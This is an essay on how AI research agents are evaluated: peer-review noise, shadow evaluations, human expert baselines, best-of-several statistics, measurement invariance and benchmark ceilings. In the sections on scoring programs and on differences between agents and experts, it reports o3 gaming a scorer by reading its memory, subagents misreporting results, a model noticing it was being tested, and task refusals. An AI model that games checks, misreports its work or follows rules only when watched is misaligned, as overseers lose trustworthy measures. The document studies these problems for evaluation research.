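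The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews. The conference had grown enormously between the two experiments, but this does not seem to have made decisions much more arbitrary.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.50, the combined reliability of three is 0.75. Three such reviewers can tell a strong paper from a weak one but still be inconsistent about the many papers near the acceptance line. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A firm rejection of an AI-written paper is therefore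 better evidence of its quality than a narrow acceptance.

### What The AI Scientist's workshop paper established

The best-known acceptance was for a paper by The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one paper an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

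Sakana put typical acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops and 20–30% for the main conferences. Even if papers from The AI Scientist were much weaker than the usual workshop submission and had only a 30% chance each, the chance that at least one of three would get in would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The workshop also invited papers about disappointing results in deep learning, which suits a system whose experiments often fail.

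The result shows that an AI system could write a whole paper that reviewers found good enough for a workshop, which was new at the time. It is weak evidence of how often the system could do so, because Sakana's staff picked the three papers from a larger batch. The staff also judged that none of them was good enough for the main conference.

Sakana reported its two failures, but developers don't have to disclose theirs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a company can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Acceptance can also reflect human help. Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, but people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

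### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the research question better than a typical conference reviewer. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors, who have spent months on the problem, grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training.

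"Measuring Open-Ended Research Ability in Humans and AI Agents" used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question in the Personas paper was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The goal of the TabPFN paper was an alarm that goes off when a particular kind of model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes in the data and work without access to the right answers.

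The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for GPUs, its own virtual machine and full web access. It could also get reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent, a separate run of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form.

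The agents originally had five days. Both handed in drafts that their own reviews had rated below the acceptance line, along with lists of what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked both agents to rewrite their papers because the prose was hard to follow. The lead author of each original paper then filled in a conference review.

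| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen considered one result respectable, an alarm that beat two existing methods on artificial data. On real data, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5.

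The agents were much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and produced complete papers. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the logs showed no sign of this, and both agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' early ideas.

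Kirgis and colleagues traced the poor papers to five recurring failures:

- Poor judgement about what is publishable. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. When reviews attacked the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better study.
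- Too little backtracking. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it never went back to look for a seventh.
- Poor awareness of time and money. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
- Instruction drift. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have meant rejection without review at NeurIPS, and one agent never used its credit for the best reviewing tool.

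Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the model or the scaffold had caused the failures. Unlike the first agent, this one spent its money too quickly. It used all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its best one properly or for writing. It did better at finding a dataset with real changes in it, but again it made no new contribution. The repeat makes it less likely that the failures were peculiar to Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw. However, both set-ups used nearly the same instructions, which required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing.

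### How much weight the rejections can bear

Two papers are too small a sample to rule out a 30% success rate, which was the surveyed collaborators' median estimate of an agent's chance of getting a "weak accept" or better. At that rate, an agent would still fail on both papers 49% of the time.

The grades also don't amount to consensual assessment, because only one person reviewed each paper. That reviewer knew that an AI had written it, had already answered the same question in a different way, and was a coauthor of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another.

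Such a bias would matter more if the grades had been borderline. A reviewer's preferences might turn a 4 into a 3, but they are unlikely to explain a 1 from someone who was certain of the verdict. Some evidence also does not depend on the reviewers, including the unspent credits, the broken page limit and the agents' own reviews, which found many of the same faults.

The diagnosis is more open to bias than the rejections. Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon, and they had a lot of freedom in interpreting the logs. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into early conclusions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they want future core teams to include people who disagree with them. Outsiders can already check some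 of the work because the team released the expert reviews, but it withheld the detailed TabPFN logs while that paper remained unpublished.

Kirgis and colleagues did not have a person answer either question in six days. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time, so the grades show that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how a researcher with the same deadline would have done. The method still has advantages over sending papers to a conference. Kirgis and colleagues reported every run, including two early ones they thought too poor to send to the reviewers, and they could see where each project went wrong.

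### Getting researchers to agree about proposals

A shadow evaluation takes an expert days per paper. Proposals are much quicker to grade, but researchers may disagree about them even more, because there are no results to look at. Baig and colleagues looked for ways to increase agreement when they built TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in groups, and all the proposals in a group answered the same motivating question. Four researchers independently scored each group from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss and revise their scores.

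Discussion would normally weaken the evidence, since two people may agree afterwards only because one of them argued better. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in the same conversation. Agreement between the pairs was 53% before discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 68% for preferences that researchers had discussed and then held with strong confidence. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

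The rise from 53% to 68% reflects both discussion and filtering, so it does not show how much discussion alone helped. Judging by the transcripts, discussion seems to have sometimes helped by clearing up one researcher's misreading of the proposal. Other disagreements were about whether a technique would work, which discussion cannot always settle.

The 77% is an approximation. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly drew a score from one of the two researchers who had not set the benchmark's answer, so the scores for two competing proposals could come from different people, one of whom might be a harsher marker. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both proposals, but this comparison was possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

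Claude Fable 5's score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model may have been only slightly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. If that is right, part of the gap between models and people comes from a specific bias, which might be easier to correct than a general lack of taste.

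### When the experts are wrong

Gong and colleagues used publication records instead of researchers' opinions as the standard. They sorted management journals into four tiers of prestige, took 120 articles from them, and reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing. Graders had to identify the tier from the pitch. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

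| Grader | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Average of eleven leading models | 31.1% |
| Best small model trained on earlier pitches and their tiers | 59.2% |

The editors did better than the leading models, but their vote was still wrong more often than right, even after Gong and colleagues left out the ties. One reason is weak agreement among the judges, which was only 0.03 to 0.05 across the human panels. Each pitch had about three expert ratings. If the reliability of one judge is roughly 0.05, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel of three a reliability of only 0.14. This estimate is probably too low, because the agreement figure counts a near miss as a complete disagreement.

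An editor could also judge an idea correctly but guess the wrong journal. A plain question can reach a top journal because the authors had excellent data, and the pitches left out methods and results. The test measures how well people can guess a paper's journal from its idea alone, which is only part of what editors do.

The trained models agreed with one another far more (0.50 to 0.60) than the people did. Because the models all learned from the same publication records, their agreement is weaker evidence that they detect quality than agreement among independent judges would be. They may share biases in those records, such as a preference for fashionable topics. They could save editors time sorting ordinary submissions and still be poor at judging unusual ideas.

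### AI judges

Averaging ten reviews from one AI model reduces the effect of random variation between them, but not the effect of biases they share. Models from different developers are more independent judges, but they may still share some biases because they were trained on much of the same text.

AI judges are attractive because they are cheap and always available. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' self-reviews did not recommend acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised most of the human experts' main criticisms. They were less good at ranking those criticisms by importance. A fatal flaw in the choice of data was listed alongside many small complaints, and the agents mostly dealt with the small ones.

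Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts as the AI reviewers. The verdicts therefore don't show whether the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. A proper test would mix agents' papers with good human ones and check whether the reviewers can separate them.

One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares this tool with reviews that also consider the materials behind a paper. It concludes that the results do not support trusting the tool on its own.

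An AI judge's errors matter more when an agent uses the judge to choose between drafts. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with experts' grades, and the agent writes ten drafts and submits the one with the highest score. On average, that draft will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale but only about 0.8 on the experts'. The rest of the apparent gain comes from features that raise the judge's score but not the experts' grades. An agent that keeps revising to raise the judge's score may add more of those features each time.

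Detailed marking schemes can make AI judges more accurate. For PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents replicate published AI papers, Giulio Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to divide 20 replications into 8,316 small requirements. An AI judge had to decide only whether a submission met each requirement, which is much easier than deciding whether a paper is good. Starace and colleagues could write the requirements because the papers already existed, but a marking scheme for a new question would have to allow for answers nobody has thought of yet.

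### Scoring programs that agents can game

Scoring programs don't grade by taste, but an agent can sometimes get a high score from one without doing the task. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to do this in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. In one case, the model was supposed to write a faster program, but it instead searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which had already been calculated, and returned that.

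This kind of cheating raises a score without any improvement in research ability, and it can be worse in more capable models because they are better at finding loopholes. Testers can hide the final test data, run the scorer where the agent cannot reach it, and read the transcripts of the best runs. Reading transcripts is the most general of these defences because it can reveal tricks nobody anticipated, but it requires some of the human labour that automatic scoring was meant to save.

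Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating in the shadow evaluations. Their agents had no single score to raise, and the final graders were people who would examine the work closely. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five errors before the final draft.

### METR's Sunlight task

METR now uses both kinds of grading. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 with a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a fixed metric, and with Sunlight, which asks an agent to do open-ended research and write a report on it. Sunlight had a supporting role, as METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final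 text.

A report from a task like Sunlight can be useful even without a precise score. In June, METR gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, an open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Testers can look for the same weaknesses in later models. A fixed metric would have hidden the first one, because the model would not have had to choose a measure of success.

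METR added more tasks that need judgement in November, when it updated its evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The staff design evaluations for a living, so they were well placed to judge, but they may also have fixed ideas about what a good one looks like. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Until models improve at that kind of grading, testers will need human experts for the research that is hardest to score.

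## Comparing agents with human experts

Testers compare agents' scores on research tests with those of human experts, so when a developer says an agent has reached "human level", that means the level of those particular experts. That level depends on whom the testers recruited, how they paid and prepared them, which tools they allowed, and whether they count the average attempt or the best one.

### Recruiting and preparing experts

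Jaffe and Sherburn looked for people whose research was close to the TasteVal tasks. Their 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although the same AI Coder ran their experiments. Each expert made one attempt, and every task had at least two attempts, with an average of three.

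METR recruited a more mixed group for RE-Bench. It included METR's professional contacts, graduate students from top doctoral programmes, and applicants for METR engineering jobs, according to METR's Neev Parikh in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. METR gave people tasks that suited their backgrounds and let them use the internet and language models.

Parikh says that the best performers generally came from the professional contacts, who included people with experience at leading AI companies, and that other recruits tended to do slightly worse. The mix of recruits therefore affected how good the agents looked. At the time, agents scored between about the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts' eight-hour results. Parikh expected them to rank lower against the world's best engineers, many of whom METR could not hire. For example, an agent that beats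 four of ten experts is at the 40th percentile, but it would drop to the 10th if three of those four were replaced by experts who beat it.

Pay can also affect effort. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology test for agents, paid experts $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. That works out to $100 an hour for someone who finishes in two hours and $40 for someone who uses all five, so the fee gives people a reason to stop at a good-enough answer. RE-Bench's job applicants had a reason to try hard, since METR used the task in its hiring process.

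| | TasteVal | RE-Bench | ABC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Researchers who had worked on related problems | Professional contacts, graduate students and job applicants | Biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent experience |
| Time limit | 40 GPU hours or 120 hours in total | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| AI help | None with designing or interpreting experiments | Allowed | None |
| Human result | Best attempt on each task | Average of attempts, or best of several for longer budgets | Average |

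Whether experts may use AI changes what the comparison measures. Without a ban, an expert could ask a model which experiment to run next, and the test would partly compare the model with itself. The human standard would also rise whenever the models improved. But many researchers now work with AI, so a ban means testing them under unusual conditions. A ban is also hard to enforce when people work from home. *ABC-Bench* checked screenshots of the experts' work and compared their answers with answers from AI models.

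*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires testers who use a human baseline to report at least the number of people and their qualifications. These details would not show how much the experts' preparation helped. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks people and models to predict the results of scientific experiments, had experts answer the same questions twice, the second time with background material. A similar comparison in TasteVal, with some experts starting without the paid reading, would show how much the reading raised the baseline.

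### The best of several attempts

The best of several attempts is usually better than the average one, even when everyone is equally able. If scores are normally distributed, two scores differ on average by 2/√π, or 1.13, standard deviations, and the better one is expected to be half that distance, 0.56 standard deviations, above the mean. The expected best of three attempts is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of six 1.27, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

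These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical example, experts average 50 and an agent averages 45, both with a standard deviation of 10.

| Attempts compared | Experts | Agent | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each | 50.0 | 45.0 | Experts |
| Best of two experts, best of six agent runs | 55.6 | 57.7 | Agent |
| Best of six of each | 62.7 | 57.7 | Experts |

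The agent looks better only because it had more attempts. Comparing unequal numbers of attempts can also hide an agent's lead. If the agent averaged 55 instead, it would beat the average expert by 5 points but fall short of the 58.5 expected from the best of three experts.

TasteVal's method favours the experts because Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's average score over six runs of a task with a baseline set by the single best expert attempt. If experts' scores are roughly normally distributed, the baseline on a task with three expert attempts is about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is therefore probably larger than its lead over the baseline.

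The best attempt may owe a lot to luck. If luck accounts for half of the variation in experts' scores, the best of three experts would score, on average, only 0.42 standard deviations above the mean on a second attempt at an equally hard task. No expert made a second attempt, so Jaffe and Sherburn cannot tell how much of the baseline came from skill.

The same issue affects *PaperBench*, the test of replicating AI papers. On three papers, the best of three attempts by people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. If the human attempts had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a typical one would have scored about 33%, which would cut the human lead by more than half.

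Whether an agent's best run should count depends on whether its user could identify that run and accept the consequences of the others. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk about early RE-Bench results, METR's Beth Barnes showed one graph chosen to reassure the audience and another chosen to alarm it. The alarming graph used a newer model, but most of the difference came from splitting the agent's eight hours into half-hour attempts and keeping the best. Barnes questioned how often this would work outside a test, since many real tasks have no clear measure of success and cannot be restarted after a mistake.

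RE-Bench let people and agents see their scores, so choosing the best attempt was easy. In a separate analysis of repeated runs, Jaffe and Sherburn kept the run with the best validation score and reported its hidden test score. A user could make the same choice without seeing the test data. Choosing the best of six research papers would be much harder, because the user would need a reliable judge of research quality.

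### How much competent researchers differ

The choice of experts would matter less if competent researchers usually approached the same problem in much the same way. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* by giving 29 teams, of 61 analysts in total, the same data and asking them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

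Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference between the groups. If a light-skinned player's odds of a red card were 4 to 1,000, a comparable dark-skinned player's odds would be between 3.6 to 1,000 and 11.7 to 1,000, depending on which team's estimate was used.

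Much of the analysts' freedom was in choosing which other variables to control for, such as a player's position or league. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs about the effect and other researchers' ratings of their methods did not readily explain the variation in results, so recruiting more experienced analysts would not necessarily have made the answers agree.

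A baseline from two or three people probably depends on which approaches they happened to choose. The red-card study is only indirect evidence of this, because nobody knew the right answer and the teams were not trying to maximise a score. Different analyses can also be equally good, whereas different approaches to a TasteVal task often get different scores. But Jaffe and Sherburn also saw their experts' performance vary widely. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) criticises AI benchmarks in general for representing human variation inadequately.

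APS's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* describes multiverse analysis, an option for researchers who can't recruit 29 teams. A researcher runs every defensible analysis and reports how the result changes. Testers could apply this to a human baseline by comparing the agent with the average, median and best expert, and by recalculating the result with each expert left out in turn. If the agent leads in every comparison, its lead doesn't depend on any one expert or on how testers summarize the experts' scores.

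### When equal scores mean equal ability

Even with well-chosen experts and equal numbers of attempts, a person and an agent could get the same score for different reasons. Psychologists face this problem when they compare groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers taking the same test. They check whether the test has measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

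Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the idea to AI models. They start from a standard equation for the score on one test item:

score = α + λ × ability + random error.

Here α is the expected score at zero ability, and λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. If either differs between people and agents, a person and an agent with the same score may differ in ability. Suppose λ is 4 for both groups, but α is 10 for people and 30 for agents because agents remember more published methods. If we ignore random error, a person who scores 50 has an ability of 10, while an agent with the same score has an ability of 5.

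In this example, an 8-point improvement still means 2 more units of ability in either group. Psychologists call this weaker property metric invariance. If it holds, testers can compare changes in scores between the groups even when they can't compare the scores themselves. A benchmark could therefore track progress from one model to the next and still be a poor guide to when models overtake people. But α can also change between models, for example if newer models remember more of the literature.

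Sühr and colleagues argue that developers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and instead design tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Some evidence from personality tests supports their argument. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three language models answered a standard questionnaire. They tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. A common measure of reliability could still give good scores, so consistent answers did not prove that the questionnaire worked.

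This objection is weaker for TasteVal, because a processor hour is the same for a person and a model. Jaffe and Sherburn need invariance only when they treat a saving in processor hours as a difference in research taste and expect it to carry over to other research.

Psychologists can look for differential item functioning, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes as an item working differently for groups of equal ability. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) uses a related check that compares each item's difficulty for people with its difficulty for models. In simulations with 50 items and up to 200 people in each group, the difficulties agreed less as more items worked differently for the two groups.

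TasteVal has far too little human data to compare agents with human experts. It has eight tasks, and no expert attempted more than one, so a low human score could mean either a hard task or a weak expert. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model's compute multipliers on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. This may be because some tasks suit models much better than people, or because some tasks had weaker experts. Having the same experts do every task would help separate these explanations, but at $9,123 an attempt, it would cost about $73,000 per expert.

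### Differences between the experts and the agents

Without a statistical test, the best available evidence is how the experts and agents worked. They differed most obviously in cost. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, which would pay for 32 runs of Opus 5.5 at $282 each. If a model's scores were normally distributed, the best of 32 runs would, on average, score about 2.1 standard deviations above the model's mean. But 32 runs would also use up to 1,280 GPU hours instead of 40. Equal spending would therefore give agents a higher limit on experiments than experts, and the compute multiplier depends on those limits being equal.

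The cost ratio also depends on engineering details. In early trials, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of running the Researcher about fivefold by making better use of stored prompts, with no change in its measured performance. Giving agents and human experts equal GPU budgets is better for comparing their skill at choosing experiments, while equal spending is more useful to a company choosing between them.

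Recall of published work is a more direct threat to invariance, because it can raise a model's score without any new reasoning. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, give the example of a task to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent gave a published design with 60 comparisons and got full marks, and its transcript showed no search for a solution. Shao and colleagues measure the effect of such shortcuts as

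G = score with the shortcut − score without it.

One study audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks for recalled answers and other shortcuts, such as reading hidden files. Where scores could be compared with and without a shortcut, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These cases show how misleading a score can be, but not how much shortcuts inflate the average score.

Recall probably matters less in TasteVal, where the problems are new and both experts and models can search the web. A model may still start out knowing many more methods than an expert can read about in 16 hours. That is an advantage in research, but it is different from learning quickly from experiments. One RE-Bench task could help separate the two, because people and agents have to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out many standard methods. If agents did much worse relative to people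 on tasks like this than on ordinary ones, recall would be a likely explanation.

The strongest experts also checked for random variation between runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. Among people, a high score may indicate careful work, because researchers who learn to get good results usually learn to check them too. Fable 5.1's high score does not support the same conclusion, so an employer who trusted it to check its own findings, as they might trust an expert with a similar score, could be disappointed.

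The interface may have made the test harder for people. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of the 49 experiments that experts proposed per run, compared with 0.5 of 24 for Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary details. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in their last ten GPU hours than in their first ten, which suggests that they were still learning how to write for the Coder. Experts also relied more on the Liaison, the model that answers questions about the Coder's progress. Every expert used it, with a median of 28 questions, compared with 69% of model runs and a median of four.

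Jaffe and Sherburn do not consider the rejections clear evidence that the setup held the experts back, since a rejected proposal used no GPU time. But rewriting one still took time and attention. Giving some experts a practice task first could show how much this mattered. If they did better on the real task than experts without practice, part of the models' lead would be due to the experts' unfamiliarity with the interface.

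Agents similarly depend on their scaffold. METR ran RE-Bench with two scaffolds. AIDE explores a branching set of possible solutions and edits a single Python file, while METR's own Modular lets the agent run commands more freely. According to Parikh, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better with AIDE, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better with Modular. How an agent compares with people can therefore depend on how well its scaffold suits it. Barnes also found that a small amount of tailoring could help some models a lot and others only a little. Testers who adjust the scaffold for each model but give experts no practice are comparing well-prepared agents with less well-prepared people.

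Models can also refuse a task that experts have agreed to do. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. Scoring everyone on the other seven tasks barely changed either model's result. Treating refusals as missing data is reasonable for measuring ability, but someone who needed the refused task done would count the refusal as a failure.

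Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed 16 runs each from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly using Fable 5.1 as the reviewer. Fable mentioned a "grader" or "verifier", separate from the scoring program, in about half of its runs. It often chose the strictest reading of the rules, and in one run it expressed concern that a small gain was not worth the risk of disqualification. Astra never mentioned being tested, although it could have suspected it without writing it down.

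The experts also knew they were being tested, so a model's awareness of the test does not by itself make the comparison unfair. Fable's caution may even have lowered its score. Awareness would matter more if a model followed the rules only when it expected someone to check, because its test results would then make it look more trustworthy than it is in ordinary work. Testers could look for this by giving a model the same problem twice, once as a benchmark and once as a routine request from a colleague.

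## Ceiling effects and the choice of scale

Comparisons between agents and experts also depend on how hard the test is. If nearly everyone who takes a test gets close to full marks, the scores can't show who is best. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. Those who studied very able children solved this problem by giving the children a test for much older students.

### Testing 13-year-olds with a college entrance exam

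Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971. The children he wanted to study already scored near the top on tests for their age, so a child at the 99th percentile and a far more able one could both get almost every question right. Stanley therefore used above-level testing, in which 12- and 13-year-olds took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which most students take about four years later. On the mathematics section, which is scored from 200 to 800, a score of about 390 put a 13-year-old in roughly the top 1% of the age group, and 700 before the age of 13 was a one-in-10,000 result.

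These differences within the top 1% were related to what the children did as adults. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2008 on 1,586 participants whom SMPY had followed for more than 25 years. Those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This was true separately among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates.

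The highest scorers were also more likely to earn doctorates. Roughly a quarter of the participants in SMPY's top 1% groups earned one, compared with 44% of 320 participants in the top 0.01%. A separate programme at Duke University identified 259 children who were about as able as those 320. By age 40, 37% of them had doctorates and 9% held patents. An ordinary test for 13-year-olds would have given most of these children similar scores, so researchers could easily have concluded that ability stops mattering above a certain level.

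The results do not show that whatever the SAT measures caused the later achievements. High scorers may also have had more educated parents, better schools or a stronger interest in mathematics. High scores also brought opportunities, since SMPY encouraged able children to skip grades or take advanced courses early. Park and colleagues' comparison of people with the same level of degree makes it less likely that qualifications alone explain the difference, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Nor do the scores predict any one child's future well, since more than 90% of the Duke group held no patent.

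Above-level testing works only for able children. Many average 13-year-olds would guess their way through the SAT and score near the bottom. This floor effect, the opposite of a ceiling effect, would hide the differences among them.

### How much one item can reveal

Item response theory, a family of statistical models for tests, explains why the harder exam was more informative. In a common version, the probability P that someone passes an item is

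P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. People whose ability equals the difficulty pass half the time. The amount that the item reveals about their ability is

information = a²P(1 − P).

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

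P(1 − P) is highest, at 0.25, for an item that someone passes half the time. For an item they pass 97% of the time, it is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029, about one ninth as much, so a test made up of such easy items would need about nine times as many to be equally precise. This is because an increase in ability that raises a 50% chance of passing to 62% raises a 97% chance only to 98%, which is much harder to detect.

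RE-Bench has become too easy in this way. A pass-or-fail version uses METR's published records of models' attempts at the seven problems Wijk and colleagues designed. On this version, Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass rate of 0.974, which is what 38 passes in 39 attempts would give. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 87% to 99.9%, or from odds of 6 to 1 to more than 1,000 to 1. The benchmark can therefore show that Opus 4.6 is well above the level of these tasks, but not how far above. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62% of the time, so the benchmark went from informative to nearly useless for leading models within a single release.

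The same version also has a floor. Ten models have a pass rate of zero, including GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the measure doesn't distinguish a model that struggled to write a coherent page of text from one that could write working programs.

Some of the ceiling comes from the pass mark, since an attempt that barely passes and one that does far better both count as 1. The original normalised scores keep that difference, which is one reason to prefer continuous scores like TasteVal's. However, continuous scores can't help much on a problem where models are already close to the best possible result.

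### METR's time horizon

Testers can add harder tasks to address a ceiling, but they then need a common scale, because passing half of a hard set means something different from passing half of an easy one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's scale, which is the time skilled people need to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

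METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

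log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). In an invented example with α = 4, β = 0.8 and time in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2^5, or 32 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which gives a horizon of about 10 minutes. METR publishes both figures but not a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to faulty ones.

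The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can keep working. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

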